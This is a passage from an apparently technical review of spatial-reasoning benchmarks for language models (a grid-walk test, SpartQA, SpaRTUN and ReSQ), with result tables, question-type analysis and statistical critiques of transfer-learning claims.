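The program generates each story by walking across a grid without visiting any point twice, and every step is needed for the answer. So k is the exact number of hops in these stories, whereas in StepGame it is only the maximum. There are eight possible answers because two objects can't overlap.

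McPheat and colleagues tested more than a dozen models on 200 shuffled stories per level, after five examples. These are the scores, in per cent, for six of them:

| k | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 98 | 98 | 99 | 98 | 99 |
| 2 | 60 | 77 | 65 | 67 | 76 | 83 |
| 5 | 29 | 37 | 21 | 62 | 51 | 65 |
| 10 | 21 | 20 | 4 | 34 | 43 | 52 |
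| 20 | 15 | 12 | 0 | 14 | 17 | 36 |
| 50 | 18 | 10 | 1 | 17 | 15 | 17 |
| 100 | 15 | 9 | 1 | 14 | 8 | 7 |

Accuracy held up to higher values of k for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also fell sharply by k = 50 and was close to chance at k = 100.

The large fall between one hop and two may be partly due to the grid convention that all steps have the same length, which the prompt doesn't mention. In one two-hop story that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, XIG is at XJE's 6 o'clock and XEL is above XIG and slightly to its right. DeepSeek-R1 answered that XEL is to the upper right of XJE. The dataset's answer is "right", which follows only if XEL is exactly as far above XIG as XJE is. About 43% of two-hop answers in such walks depend on equal steps. A model that got all of those wrong and everything else right would score 57%, not far below GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The examples contain clues to the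 convention, and o4-mini's score of 83% suggests that it usually used them.

o1 often replied that the story didn't give enough information. McPheat and colleagues count this as an error, because their solver finds a single answer to every question. But the solver has the grid built into its rules, and without the grid o1's reply would often be correct.

The comparison of ordered and shuffled stories gives the chain-building explanation its best support. All the examples in these prompts were ordered.

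| k | o4-mini, ordered | o4-mini, shuffled | GPT-4o, ordered | GPT-4o, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 74% | 39% | 29% |
| 10 | 80% | 65% | 24% | 20% |
| 20 | 77% | 48% | 16% | 14% |
| 50 | 69% | 16% | 18% | 19% |
| 100 | 39% | 7% | 14% | 16% |

On 50-hop stories, o4-mini answered more than two thirds correctly when they were ordered but did little better than chance when they were shuffled. Order affected GPT-4o's accuracy much less. GPT-4o's replies averaged about six tokens (words or pieces of words), too short to include written reasoning, while o4-mini used more than 2,000 tokens on 10-hop stories.

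McPheat and colleagues designed this comparison to detect overgeneralisation, in which a model learns an order-based method from the examples and misapplies it. This doesn't seem to have happened with o4-mini, which scored 65% on shuffled stories at k = 10 after ordered examples and only 52% after shuffled ones.

Both models did much worse when the direction words were nonsense. The prompt gave each example in both nonsense and English, and the models had to work out the vocabulary. On one-hop questions (k = 1), GPT-4o fell from 99% to 37% and o4-mini from 99% to 51%. These questions need no composition, so much of the difficulty must lie in decoding the words. The prompt makes this harder, because three of its 25 sentence pairs contradict the others. "Voure" means "right" in most of the examples, but one pair matches it with 6 o'clock.

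The Swedish prompt contains a similar error. One sentence has "upper left" where the English has "lower left", so the answer printed beneath the story no longer follows from it. GPT-4o scored 82% on one-hop questions in Swedish and 99% in English, though it isn't clear how much of the gap is due to mistranslation. McPheat and colleagues describe the dataset as correct by construction and confirm this with the solver. But their check reverses the program that generates the stories, so it can confirm the geometry but not that each sentence means what its template is supposed to mean. StepGame's swapped templates would probably have passed the same check.

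McPheat and colleagues also had language models translate the stories for the solver, as Yang and colleagues had done. With this method, GPT-4o scored about 90% at k = 10, compared with 21% when it answered directly, but only about 20% at k = 100. The models had to translate each story all at once, and as the stories got longer, the models left out relations or invented new ones. Yang and colleagues had avoided this by giving GPT-3 one sentence at a time.

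## SpartQA: nested object references and four question types

Mirzaee and colleagues published SpartQA in June 2021, the year before StepGame. A SpartQA question may identify one object solely by its position relative to a second object, and the second solely by its own position. StepGame, by contrast, names every object with a single letter, so a reader never has to work out which object a phrase refers to. SpartQA has four types of question and two parts, one written by people and one by a program. Some later work, such as *Dspy-based Neural-Symbolic Pipeline to Enhance Spatial Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), spells the name "SparQA".

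### One collection of images, two sets of stories

Both parts use images from NLVR, an older dataset. Each image has three square blocks in a row, containing squares, circles and triangles of various sizes and colours.

For SpartQA-Human, two student volunteers looked at random images and wrote stories, questions and answers. They could rearrange the blocks, for example by putting one above another. Mirzaee and colleagues told them to leave out some objects and relations to keep the stories from becoming tedious and so that readers would have to make inferences. Each story, with its 8 to 16 questions, took 45 to 60 minutes to write. The full set has 616 training questions and 510 test questions, and took about 100 hours to create.

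The volunteers shortened and varied their descriptions. *Neuro-symbolic Training for Spatial Reasoning over Natural Language* (Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2024) reprints one of the stories, in which "a large yellow circle" becomes "the large circle" a sentence later. A question about the story refers to "the small black thing".

A program wrote SpartQA-Auto, in these steps:

1. It picks some blocks and objects from an image at random.
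2. It reads the relations between objects in the same block from their coordinates, and makes up relations between the blocks.
3. A grammar turns these relations into sentences. A sentence can contain a pronoun, join two relations, or refer to something as "the object which is to the right of the big square".
4. The program applies rules such as transitivity until it has found every relation that follows from the stated ones.
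5. It picks objects to ask about, writes the question and looks up the answer among the relations it has found.

The program records which object each phrase refers to, so it never has to interpret its own sentences. The stories average nine sentences and the questions 23 tokens. The training set has 93,673 questions, and each test set has about 15,000.

SpartQA-Auto has more varied sentence structures than bAbI, but not a more varied vocabulary. Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi point out that it uses a single expression for each type of relation, while the volunteers used several. Li and colleagues' objection that SpaRTUN's descriptions are unnatural also applies to SpartQA-Auto.

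### Working out a nested reference

 

One of the sample stories from SpartQA-Auto describes six squares, all medium-sized, spread over three blocks. In paraphrase:

- Block B is to the right of block C and below block A.
- A contains, from top to bottom, black square two, a blue square and black square one. Black square one touches the bottom edge of A.
- B contains one black square.
- C contains a black square with a blue square below it.

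The question asks for the relation between two squares. One is the black square in C. The other is the square below a black square touching the bottom edge of a block. A reader can solve it like this:

1. **Start with the innermost phrase.** The only black square known to touch the bottom edge of its block is black square one, in A.
2. **Find the square below it.** Nothing else in A is below it. Block B is below A, so B's black square is below it too. The height of C relative to A is unknown, so the squares in C don't qualify. The phrase therefore stands for the black square in B.
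3. **Compare the two squares.** B is to the right of C, so the square in C is to the left of the square in B. The answer is "left".

In step 2, the reader has to compose relations to find out which square the question is about, so working out what a phrase means and composing relations overlap here, unlike in the example of the mug and the lamp. A reader who overlooked the bottom edge might choose the blue square in C, which is also below a black square, and would then answer "above" even if the comparison in step 3 were correct.

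Nesting can also make a question ambiguous. The words about touching the edge could describe the lower square instead of the upper one. The phrase would then refer to black square one, which is below black square two and touches the edge. The answer would be "do not know", because nothing in the story relates C to A. Most readers would probably choose the intended reading.

### The four types and the open-world assumption

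**Find-relation (FR)** questions, like the one above, ask how two objects are related. The options are left, right, above, below, touching, near, far and "do not know", and more than one can be correct.

**Find-block (FB)** questions ask which blocks contain, or don't contain, a certain object. One question about the sample story asks which blocks have a medium thing below a black square. All three do, though block B qualifies only because its square is below the squares in block A.

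**Choose-object (CO)** questions name two objects and ask which of them has a given relation to a third. The answer can be either object, both or neither.

**Yes/no (YN)** questions ask whether a relation holds, and the answer can also be "do not know". Many contain "any" or "all". One question about the sample story asks whether some square is below black square two and above all black squares that touch the bottom edge of a block. The answer is "yes", because the blue square in block A meets both conditions.

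"Do not know" is a possible answer because the stories follow the open-world assumption, under which an unstated relation may still hold. For a YN question, the program answers "yes" if it has found the relation, "no" if it has found the opposite relation, and "do not know" otherwise.

The other types don't apply this assumption consistently. Another question about the sample story asks which blocks have no blue square to the left of a medium square, and the answer is A and B. The blue square in A might well be to the left of something, so A belongs in the answer only if an unstated relation counts as false. CO questions similarly have no separate answer for "unknown".

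FR questions have an "unknown" option, but Mirzaee and colleagues report that it is correct for only 0.32% of those in the main SpartQA-Auto test set, compared with 25.9% of the YN questions. So the YN questions are the main test of whether a model can tell "false" from "unknown".

### The 2021 results

Mirzaee and colleagues tested three language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet. They first trained each model on SpartQA-Auto, then tested it on two sets of program-written questions. The "seen" set uses the same vocabulary as the training data. In the "unseen" set, the program randomly replaces some words, such as "square" with "rectangle", "above" with "top" and "medium" with "midsize", but the reasoning stays the same. Before testing the models on SpartQA-Human, the researchers also trained them on its 616 training questions.

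XLNet did best overall. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its last two columns refer to the human-written questions.

| Type | Seen | Reworded | Human text | Majority baseline | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB | 98.00 | 84.85 | 73.07 | 28.84 | 91.66 |
| FR | 94.60 | 91.63 | 57.14 | 24.52 | 95.23 |
| CO | 97.11 | 90.88 | 50.46 | 40.18 | 91.66 |
| YN | 79.91 | 78.54 | 39.69 | 53.60 | 90.69 |

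These are old results from small models. New words lowered XLNet's scores by 13 points on FB questions and by one to six points on the others. Moving to human text lowered its scores on FR, CO and YN questions by a further 34 to 40 points, so unfamiliar names for shapes and colours can't account for most of the drop.

People found the human-written text no harder than SpartQA-Auto. Graduate students who had studied some examples averaged about 92% on the human-written text and scored between 85% and 94.44% on the four question types in SpartQA-Auto. They answered only 100 questions from each part, so the figures for single types are rough. For instance, the 95.23% for FR questions on the human-written text corresponds to 20 right answers out of 21.

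The volunteers who wrote the human part phrased things more freely than the program did, chose what to leave out and decided what to ask. XLNet's skill at SpartQA-Auto didn't carry over well to this part, even with extra training on human examples and scenes from the same collection, but the comparison can't show which of these differences was responsible.

### Consistency and contrast tests

A model can get a question right for a bad reason, so Mirzaee and colleagues followed up each model's correct answers to the seen questions with two kinds of altered question.

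A consistency question covers the same information as the original question in another form, so someone who knows the original answer can answer it without rereading the story. If the blue circle is to the left of the big shape, a consistency question might be "Where is the big shape relative to the blue circle?" A contrast question makes a small change to the original that alters the answer. For example, the blue circle may be below the black triangle but not below all triangles, so replacing "the black triangle" with "all triangles" changes the answer from yes to no.

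| Test | BERT | ALBERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB consistency | 69.44% | 84.77% | 85.20% |
| FR consistency | 76.13% | 82.42% | 88.56% |
| FR contrast | 42.47% | 41.69% | 50.00% |
| CO consistency | 16.99% | 58.42% | 71.10% |
| CO contrast | 15.58% | 62.51% | 72.31% |
| YN consistency | 48.07% | 48.78% | 51.08% |
| YN contrast | 71.41% | 69.19% | 69.18% |

XLNet scored 94.60% on FR questions but only 50% on the contrast versions. If the questions with a contrast version are typical, it got both versions right about 47% of the time. The same calculation for YN questions and their consistency versions gives about 41%. BERT scored 17% on CO consistency, below the 25% expected from choosing randomly among four answers.

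Mirzaee and colleagues conclude that the high scores on seen questions probably come from overfitting to the training data. The results support this, but fixed rules generated the altered questions, and some may have had forms that were rare in training. A model that understood the original question could still fail on an altered one because its form was unfamiliar.

### Why yes/no questions had the lowest scores

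BERT (47.42%), ALBERT (41.75%) and XLNet (39.69%) all scored below the majority baseline on human-written YN questions. This is surprising because a complete answer to an FR question settles every simple YN question about the same two objects. The YN answer is "yes" if the FR answer includes the relation, "no" if it includes the opposite relation, and "do not know" if it includes neither. A YN question about two definite objects therefore can't require more spatial inference than the matching FR question, so harder spatial inference doesn't explain the low scores.

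**Quantifiers.** Mirzaee and colleagues added "any" and "all" to YN questions because these are usually simpler, and they suspect that the added words made the questions hard. This is reasonable, because answering "no" to "Is any blue circle above the triangle?" requires checking every blue circle. If one circle's position is unknown, the answer changes from "no" to "do not know".

This could explain much of the gap on SpartQA-Auto, where XLNet scored 15 to 18 points lower on YN questions than on the other types. It is less convincing for the human text, since it isn't clear how often the volunteers used such words. The contrast test also gives it little support. The models did better on YN contrast questions than on YN consistency questions, even though the paper's example of a contrast question replaces "the black triangle" with "all triangles".

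Quantifiers can also lead to wrong labels. Li (2025), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that the program that generates SpaRTUN, the successor to SpartQA-Auto, picks "the", "a", "any" or "all" at random and treats them as equivalent. One question asks whether a medium yellow apple is to the south of a fruit. The program based its answer, "no", on two particular pieces of fruit, although the story mentions two such apples and leaves both answers possible. SpartQA-Auto may not have this fault, because Mirzaee and colleagues describe looking up every object that matches a phrase. People scored 90% on its YN questions and 85% on its FB questions, so there is no sign that its YN labels are especially bad.

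A single chain of relations is enough to justify a "yes", but "do not know" requires checking that no chain exists. On the seen YN questions, a model that got every "yes" and "no" right but never answered "do not know" would score 74.1%. BERT, ALBERT and XLNet all scored between 78% and 80%, though their scores on CO questions differed by as much as 26 points. The similar YN scores suggest that the models share a difficulty, possibly with "do not know" answers. They might also have guessed from the form of the question. Testing them without the story would help to distinguish between these explanations.

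Results on the human text provide some evidence against this explanation. Premsri and Kordjamshidi allowed only "yes" and "no", and BERT scored 54.54% on a version with 143 YN questions. It had scored 49.65% in Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi's earlier test, which had the same number of questions but allowed all three answers. Removing the third answer may have helped a little, but 54.54% is still about what a model would get by always giving the most common answer, so the change didn't reveal any hidden ability.

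**Label imbalance.** Mirzaee and colleagues suggested that accuracy was misleading because one answer was more common than the others. They therefore also computed F1 scores. The F1 score for an answer combines precision, P, the share of the model's uses of that answer that are right, with recall, R, the share of the questions with that answer that the model gets right:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

By this measure, the majority baseline scored 35, BERT 50, and BERT trained on SpartQA-Auto 48. There is no such figure for XLNet, which had the lowest accuracy.

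These F1 scores are weaker evidence than they seem. A model that always gives the most common answer has a precision of 0.536 and a recall of 1 for that answer, so its F1 is 0.70. Its F1 for an answer it never gives is 0. The average over two answers is 0.35, which matches the published baseline. Almost any model that varies its answers will beat a baseline this low. If few of the correct answers were "do not know", guessing "yes" or "no" at random would score about 0.50, at least as high as BERT.

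Imbalance may still have affected scores in another way, because a model trained on SpartQA-Auto learns how often each answer occurs there, and the volunteers' questions may have had a different mix. In Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi's later test, this training raised BERT's FR score on the human text from 18.18% to 48.05% but lowered its YN score from 49.65% to 39.86%. Learning the wrong answer frequencies could explain the drop in YN. However, the same kind of training had raised BERT's YN score by two points in the 2021 test.

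Under strict scoring, a model that finds only some of the right answers to an FR question gets no credit. This makes FR questions harder than YN questions, so it can't explain why the YN scores were lower. It also has little effect in SpartQA-Auto, where the shares of the FR answers in the main test set add up to about 107%, so at most about 7% of the questions have more than one right answer. The issue is more serious in SpaRTUN, and Rajpal and colleagues stress that its FR questions require models to recover multiple relations.

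Another scoring decision did favour FR questions. The volunteers disagreed about what counts as near or far, so Mirzaee and colleagues ignored those two relations when scoring FR answers on the human text, but they don't describe doing the same for YN questions. People still got about 91% of the YN questions right, so the disagreement can't have affected many of them.

The human-written test set is small, with 194 YN questions and just over 100 of each other type. BERT's 47.42% on the YN questions is 92 right answers, 12 fewer than the baseline. That score is compatible with a true accuracy between about 40% and 54%, so the shortfall could be chance. XLNet had 77 right answers, for a range of about 33% to 47%, so chance is a poor explanation for its shortfall. The real ranges are somewhat wider, because the 510 test questions come from only about 32 to 64 stories, and a model that misreads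 a story may get several of its questions wrong.

Quantifiers and "do not know" answers are the most plausible explanations for the results on SpartQA-Auto. On the human text, a poorly suited habit of answering combined with poor understanding of the stories fits the results better, though nobody has tested this directly.

### What question types can reveal about a model

Premsri and Kordjamshidi used only the YN questions from SpartQA-Human, because they need more reasoning steps and had proved more challenging. The low scores of 2021 don't show that these questions need more reasoning steps. The questions are also not out of reach for language models in general, since GPT-4 answered 77.62% of them correctly in Premsri and Kordjamshidi's tests without any examples. It scored 68.75% on a second set of human-written questions, which they made by the same method. Because two sets of the same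 type differ by nine points, a difference of that size between types doesn't show much.

The order of the other types is just as hard to interpret, because the question types were tested with different networks. On the human text, XLNet scored highest on finding a block (FB), then finding a relation (FR), then choosing an object (CO). The order is the same after correcting for the majority baseline, which gives 0.62 for FB, 0.43 for FR, 0.17 for CO and −0.30 for YN. However, the models for FB and CO questions had an extra layer and judged each candidate answer separately, so the gaps may partly reflect the models rather than the difficulty of the questions.

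Comparisons within a question type are safer. XLNet's FB score fell by 13 points when only the words changed, so it depended on familiar words for those questions. Its FR score on program-written text greatly overstated how well it would do on human-written text. Its YN answers on human-written text gave no evidence of spatial reasoning, although that doesn't prove it had none.

A fair test of question type would use questions about the same relation in different forms. The story that Premsri and Kordjamshidi reprint has such a pair. The YN question asks whether the small black thing is to the right of the medium black thing, and the FR question asks for the position of the first relative to the second. A model that answers "right" to the FR question and "no" to the YN question has found the relation but failed to use it. Average scores for each question type can't reveal this error because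 they don't show how a model answered the two questions together.

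## SpaRTUN and ReSQ: does training on synthetic text help with real descriptions?

SpartQA-Auto's training text uses only one expression for each relation and describes only coloured shapes. Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi thought this too narrow to help much with ordinary descriptions, and in 2022 they released two datasets to test the idea. A program generated SpaRTUN, which is mainly for training. ReSQ is a test made up of descriptions of photographs and questions about them, all written by people.

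### What SpaRTUN adds to SpartQA

SpaRTUN uses the same image collection as SpartQA and builds on the same grammar. It defines sixteen types of relation: the eight of RCC-8, six directions, near and far. The program that generates the examples never uses "equal", so only fifteen occur. The images have no depth, so the program relabels left and right as behind and front in a random subset of examples. A model can therefore learn from SpaRTUN that "in front of" is the opposite of "behind", but not that the front of a house is the side with the door.

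The wording is also more varied. "Left" can appear as "on the left side of", "to the left-hand side of" or "west of", and fruit in boxes can replace the shapes. Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi also made a simpler version, SpaRTUN-S, with one expression per relation, which lets researchers test whether the varied wording matters.

A reasoner written in Prolog, a logic programming language, works out the answers. The program looks for chains of relations that link two objects and uses the reasoner to check whether each chain implies a relation between them. If it doesn't, as when all we know about two apples is that they are in the same box, the program drops the chain. It favours the longest chains and skips relations that are stated directly, so the questions take more than one step of reasoning. The story contains the chain and some facts that the question doesn't need.

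In one sample story, box two is south of, west of and far from box three, which contains a watermelon. Asked where box two is relative to the watermelon, a model has to answer left (west), below (south) and far. The published summary of the rules covers the first two relations but has no rule that carries "far" from a box to its contents, so the reasoner must contain rules that the summary omits. Find-relation (FR) answers contain about 1.75 relations on average, based on the sum of the published relation frequencies.

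SpaRTUN's training set has about 20,000 yes/no (YN) questions and 18,000 FR questions. After training on them, BERT scored 92.83% on SpaRTUN's YN test questions and 93.66% on the FR ones. SpaRTUN is therefore not a hard test for a model trained on it, and it is more useful to ask whether the training helps on other datasets.

### ReSQ and the lamp on the ceiling

The descriptions in ReSQ come from MSpRL, a collection of photo descriptions in which annotators had already marked the spatial phrases. Three undergraduates wrote yes/no questions about the descriptions, spending about 20 minutes on each description and 210 hours in total. Another student removed the incorrect questions. This left 1,008 questions for training, 333 for development and 610 for testing, split equally between "yes" and "no" answers. People score 90.38% on ReSQ.

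One description has a grey car parked in front of a grey house with plants on the balcony. The first question is whether the plants are in front of the car. The answer is "no", but reaching it requires knowing that a balcony is part of a house. The second is whether the plants are in the house. The official answer is "yes", though some people would object that a balcony is outside. In SpaRTUN, "in" always means that one thing lies within the boundary of another, so training on SpaRTUN could mislead a model here.

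Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi's example of common knowledge is "a lamp hanging on the ceiling", from which a reader can infer that the lamp is above everything else in the room. Suppose the room also has a bed, which the text doesn't relate to the lamp or the ceiling. Adding the fact that the ceiling is above the bed wouldn't be enough to derive that the lamp is above the bed with SpaRTUN's rules, because both would be below the ceiling, and two things below a third can stand in any relation to each other. The reader also has to know that beds stand on the floor and that lamps usually hang well above the furniture.

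A rule that anything hanging from a ceiling is above the other objects in the room would fail for a second lamp or a ceiling fan, and the next photograph would need a different rule. Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi acknowledge that they don't address this part of the problem.

Premsri and Kordjamshidi report that 12.30% of ReSQ's test questions need one hop and 23.93% need two. The remaining 64% have "unclassified" depth and tend to depend on common knowledge. SpaRTUN has no comparable questions, since its reasoner can derive every relation in its questions from the story.

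### The 2022 transfer experiment

Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi first trained BERT on one of the synthetic datasets, a step called further pretraining. They then fine-tuned it on the target dataset's training questions and tested it. For comparison, they also fine-tuned BERT on the target dataset alone. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| First trained on | ReSQ | SpartQA-Human FR | SpartQA-Human YN | StepGame, k = 10 | bAbI task 17 | bAbI task 19 |
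|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra source | 57.37 | 18.18 | 49.65 | 33.62 | 87.39 | 34.53 |
| SpartQA-Auto | 55.08 | 48.05 | 39.86 | 44.03 | 90.42 | 100 |
| StepGame | 60.14 | 11.68 | 44.05 | – | 87.39 | 99.89 |
| SpaRTUN-S | 58.03 | 37.66 | 44.75 | 42.72 | 92.43 | 98.99 |
| SpaRTUN | 63.60 | 50.64 | 48.25 | 45.68 | 90.02 | 99.89 |
| *Majority baseline* | 50.21 | 24.52 | 53.60 | – | 51.9 | 10.6 |

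BERT can solve both bAbI tasks when it has all the training data, so the researchers gave it only 1,000 examples for task 17 and 500 for task 19.

Training on SpaRTUN gives the best scores on ReSQ, SpartQA-Human's FR questions and StepGame at k = 10. But on ReSQ it closes less than a fifth of the gap between BERT's original score and people's. After correction for the majority baseline, BERT's score rises from 0.14 to 0.27, compared with 0.81 for people.

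### Which differences are larger than chance

The human-written test sets are small. A rough 95% margin for a score p on n questions is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The margin of error is about 4 percentage points for ReSQ's 610 questions, 8 for SpartQA-Human's 143 yes/no questions, 11 for its 77 find-relation questions, and 1 for StepGame, which has 10,000 items per level.

The margin of error for a difference between two scores is about 1.4 times the margin for a single score if the two models' errors are independent. Models that answer the same questions usually get some of the same ones wrong, which would narrow the margin, but the amount can't be calculated from the published scores. The table uses the wider margin to be cautious.

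| Test | Comparison | Difference in points | Margin | Larger than the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReSQ | SpaRTUN vs no source | +6.2 (38 questions) | 5.5 | Yes, narrowly |
| ReSQ | SpaRTUN vs StepGame | +3.5 (21 questions) | 5.5 | No |
| ReSQ | StepGame vs no source | +2.8 (17 questions) | 5.5 | No |
| ReSQ | SpartQA-Auto vs no source | −2.3 (14 questions) | 5.6 | No |
| SpartQA-Human FR | SpaRTUN vs no source | +32.5 (25 questions) | 14 | Yes |
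| SpartQA-Human FR | SpaRTUN vs SpartQA-Auto | +2.6 (2 questions) | 16 | No |
| SpartQA-Human YN | SpaRTUN vs SpartQA-Auto | +8.4 (12 questions) | 11.5 | No |
| SpartQA-Human YN | SpartQA-Auto vs no source | −9.8 (14 questions) | 11.5 | No |
| StepGame, k = 10 | SpaRTUN vs no source | +12.1 | 1.3 | Yes |

Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi cite the two SpartQA-Human comparisons between SpaRTUN and SpartQA-Auto as evidence that SpaRTUN transfers better. On the FR questions, SpaRTUN's advantage is two questions out of 77. They also report that SpaRTUN improves results on ReSQ by 5.5%. That figure matches its lead over SpaRTUN-S. Its lead over BERT without first training on a source dataset is 6.2 points.

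On bAbI task 19, every source produces a gain of about 65 points, which is far outside any margin. The gains on task 17 are small. The largest, from SpaRTUN-S, is 5 points against a margin of under 3.

These margins account only for the chance selection of test questions, not for variation between training runs, which can be considerable when a model trains on so few examples. Several ReSQ questions can also share one description, so the 610 questions carry less information than 610 unrelated ones would.

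### Do varied relations and wording explain the gains?

Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi say SpaRTUN transfers well because it covers more relation types and more ways of expressing them. The four sources allow a rough check of both parts, so the ReSQ scores are repeated below, arranged by these two properties.

| | Fewer relation types | More relation types |
|---|---|---|
| One expression per relation | SpartQA-Auto: 55.08% | SpaRTUN-S: 58.03% |
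| Varied expressions | StepGame: 60.14% | SpaRTUN: 63.60% |

Varied wording is associated with an average gain of 5.3 points, and a wider range of relation types with a gain of 3.2. The margin of error for each average is about 4 points, so only the gain for wording is clearly larger than chance. Surprisingly, training on StepGame gave better results on photo descriptions than training on SpartQA-Auto, even though StepGame covers only directions and SpartQA-Auto also covers containment, contact and distance. StepGame's crowdsourced wordings may be the reason.

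This experiment is confounded because StepGame and SpartQA-Auto differ in much more than wording. StepGame has only FR questions, so BERT had trained on a different kind of question before it was fine-tuned on ReSQ. SpaRTUN and SpaRTUN-S are a fairer comparison, and their results on ReSQ differ by 5.6 points, almost exactly the margin.

Results on the other targets support the explanation less. On StepGame at k = 10, the three sources raise BERT's score by 9 to 12 points, and SpartQA-Auto, which has only one expression per relation, does better than SpaRTUN-S. On bAbI's task 17, SpaRTUN-S beats the full SpaRTUN. Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi suggest that the simple version does better because it resembles the task more closely. That is plausible, but it means a source's similarity to the target can matter more than its breadth.

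Training on SpaRTUN made almost no difference on StepGame up to k = 3 but added 12 to 14 points from k = 5 onwards. These gains can't come from learning StepGame's composition rules in advance either. Rizvi and colleagues point out that the two datasets' rules conflict, so a model has to unlearn some of SpaRTUN's logic. A likely reason for the gains is that BERT had already practised finding the relevant sentences in a long story, which would help whatever the rules are.

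The same paper tests more directly whether varied wording helps a model to read spatial descriptions. In spatial role labelling, a model marks the phrases for the object being located, the reference object and the relation between them. On SpartQA-Human, BERT's F1 score on this task was 55.8 without synthetic training data, 57.28 after training on SpartQA-Auto and 72.43 after training on SpaRTUN. This is good evidence that varied wording helps with reading. But the two synthetic datasets led to almost the same number of correct FR answers on SpartQA-Human, 37 and 39, so the better reading didn't clearly produce better answers.

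Training on SpaRTUN helped little on MSpRL, the photo descriptions behind ReSQ. It left the F1 score for finding phrases at about 88 and raised the score for linking them into relations from 69.12 to 71.23. If SpaRTUN improves answers on ReSQ mainly by teaching models to read real descriptions, the improvement on MSpRL should be larger.

### Learning how to answer

Some of the largest gains may come more from learning the answer format than from learning spatial reasoning. Without first training on synthetic text, BERT scored 18.18% on SpartQA-Human's FR questions, below the majority baseline of 24.52%. It had seen only 149 training questions of this type, which may be too few to learn even how to give an answer that can contain several relations. SpartQA-Auto and SpaRTUN both provide thousands of examples in that format. StepGame's questions each have a single answer, and after training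 on it BERT answered only 9 of the 77 FR questions correctly.

A 2021 experiment also supports this. Mirzaee and colleagues trained BERT on the SpartQA-Auto material in three forms before fine-tuning it on SpartQA-Human. The table shows its average accuracy over all four question types.

| Extra training before SpartQA-Human | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 30.17% |
| Filling in missing words in the stories | 32.90% |
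| Filling in missing words in the stories and in questions rewritten as statements | 34.88% |
| Answering the questions | 47.25% |

Reading the synthetic stories helped very little, so the benefit came mainly from practice in answering questions about them. The benefit also varied widely by question type. Accuracy rose from 16.34% to 62.5% on questions about which block contains an object, but only from 45.36% to 47.42% on yes/no questions, still below the majority baseline. Answering the questions gives practice in both spatial reasoning and the answer format, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

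Mirzaee and colleagues also tested two benchmarks other than SpartQA. On bAbI, BERT needed 2,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, but only 1,000 if it had first been trained on SpartQA-Auto. With 5,000 examples, both versions reached 100%, so the synthetic data reduced the number of bAbI examples BERT needed but didn't raise its final score.

The other target was boolQ, a set of yes/no questions that people typed into a search engine, each paired with a Wikipedia passage. BERT's accuracy rose from 71.9% to 74.2%. This gain is just larger than the margin of about 2.2 points for a development set of 3,270 questions. Few of these questions are about where things are, so knowledge of spatial relations is an unlikely cause. Mirzaee and colleagues think BERT got better at multi-step reasoning, and noticed that many of the questions it answered correctly needed this. More practice with yes/no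 questions is another possible cause.

### A rerun in which the ReSQ gain disappears

Premsri and Kordjamshidi, from the same laboratory, later repeated part of the transfer experiment. Each cell shows BERT's accuracy without and with SpaRTUN.

| Test | 2022 experiment | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| ReSQ | 57.37% → 63.60% | 60.98% → 61.15% |
| StepGame, k = 10 | 33.62% → 45.68% | 28.16% → 40.12% |
| SpartQA-Human YN | 49.65% → 48.25% | 54.54% → 55.94% |

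On StepGame, both scores are about 5.5 points lower than in 2022, but the gain is again 12 points, so that result looks solid. Because the training set-up can shift scores this much, the differences of one to three points between sources on StepGame are hard to trust, even though they exceed the sampling margin.

Training on SpaRTUN helped BERT answer 38 more ReSQ questions correctly in the first experiment, but only one more in the rerun. The gain shrank because BERT scored higher without SpaRTUN than it had in the first experiment, and lower with it. The rerun used more training, with 12 passes through SpaRTUN instead of 4 and 100 through ReSQ instead of 50. But if the benefit depends on such choices, it isn't a dependable effect of the data. The two gains average about 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

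Premsri and Kordjamshidi also tried to make training on SpaRTUN more effective by training models to follow its logical rules. For each question, they added the intermediate steps as further questions and penalised contradictions between the answers. For instance, a model that answers that the white object is above the orange one should also answer that the orange one is below the white one. They score such an implication as min(1, b/a), where a is the probability the model gives to the first statement and b is its probability for the second. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, the score is 0.5, and training pushes it towards 1.

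This raised BERT's score at k = 10 on StepGame from 40.12% to 44.05%, but on ReSQ only from 61.15% to 61.31%. Flan-T5, a model that generates its answers as text, scored 61.80% on ReSQ without training on a source dataset first, 62.30% after training on SpaRTUN, and 64.43% when the logic penalty was added. The total gain is 2.6 points, or 16 questions, which is about half the margin. Premsri and Kordjamshidi conclude that the method helps more with multi-step reasoning than with common knowledge. The StepGame result fits this conclusion, but the ReSQ subsets are too small to confirm it.

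### Testing on ReSQ without training on it

In all these experiments, the models also trained on ReSQ's own questions. Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi report in their later work on symbolic reasoning that BERT trained on SpaRTUN alone got 300 of the 610 ReSQ questions right (49.18%), slightly below the majority baseline of 50.21%. The same kind of model scores above 90% on SpaRTUN's own yes/no questions.

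Training on SpaRTUN didn't give BERT a skill it could apply directly to real descriptions. At most, it made the 1,008 ReSQ training questions more useful. Training on those questions raised the SpaRTUN-trained model from 49.18% to 63.60%, while BERT trained on them without SpaRTUN reached 57.37%.

BERT may have learned something relevant despite scoring only 49%. A model that gives the same answer to nearly every question would score about 50% on ReSQ, even if its confidence was slightly higher when the correct answer was "yes". Training on SpaRTUN could produce this pattern, because its "yes" answers always follow from stated relations, while many in ReSQ don't. Two BERT-based models with additional training on extracting relations scored 51.96% and 53.32% under the same conditions, which is also compatible with guessing. A pipeline that passed extracted relations to a symbolic solver did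 no better, at 47.21%, although its extraction modules were trained on both SpaRTUN and photo descriptions.

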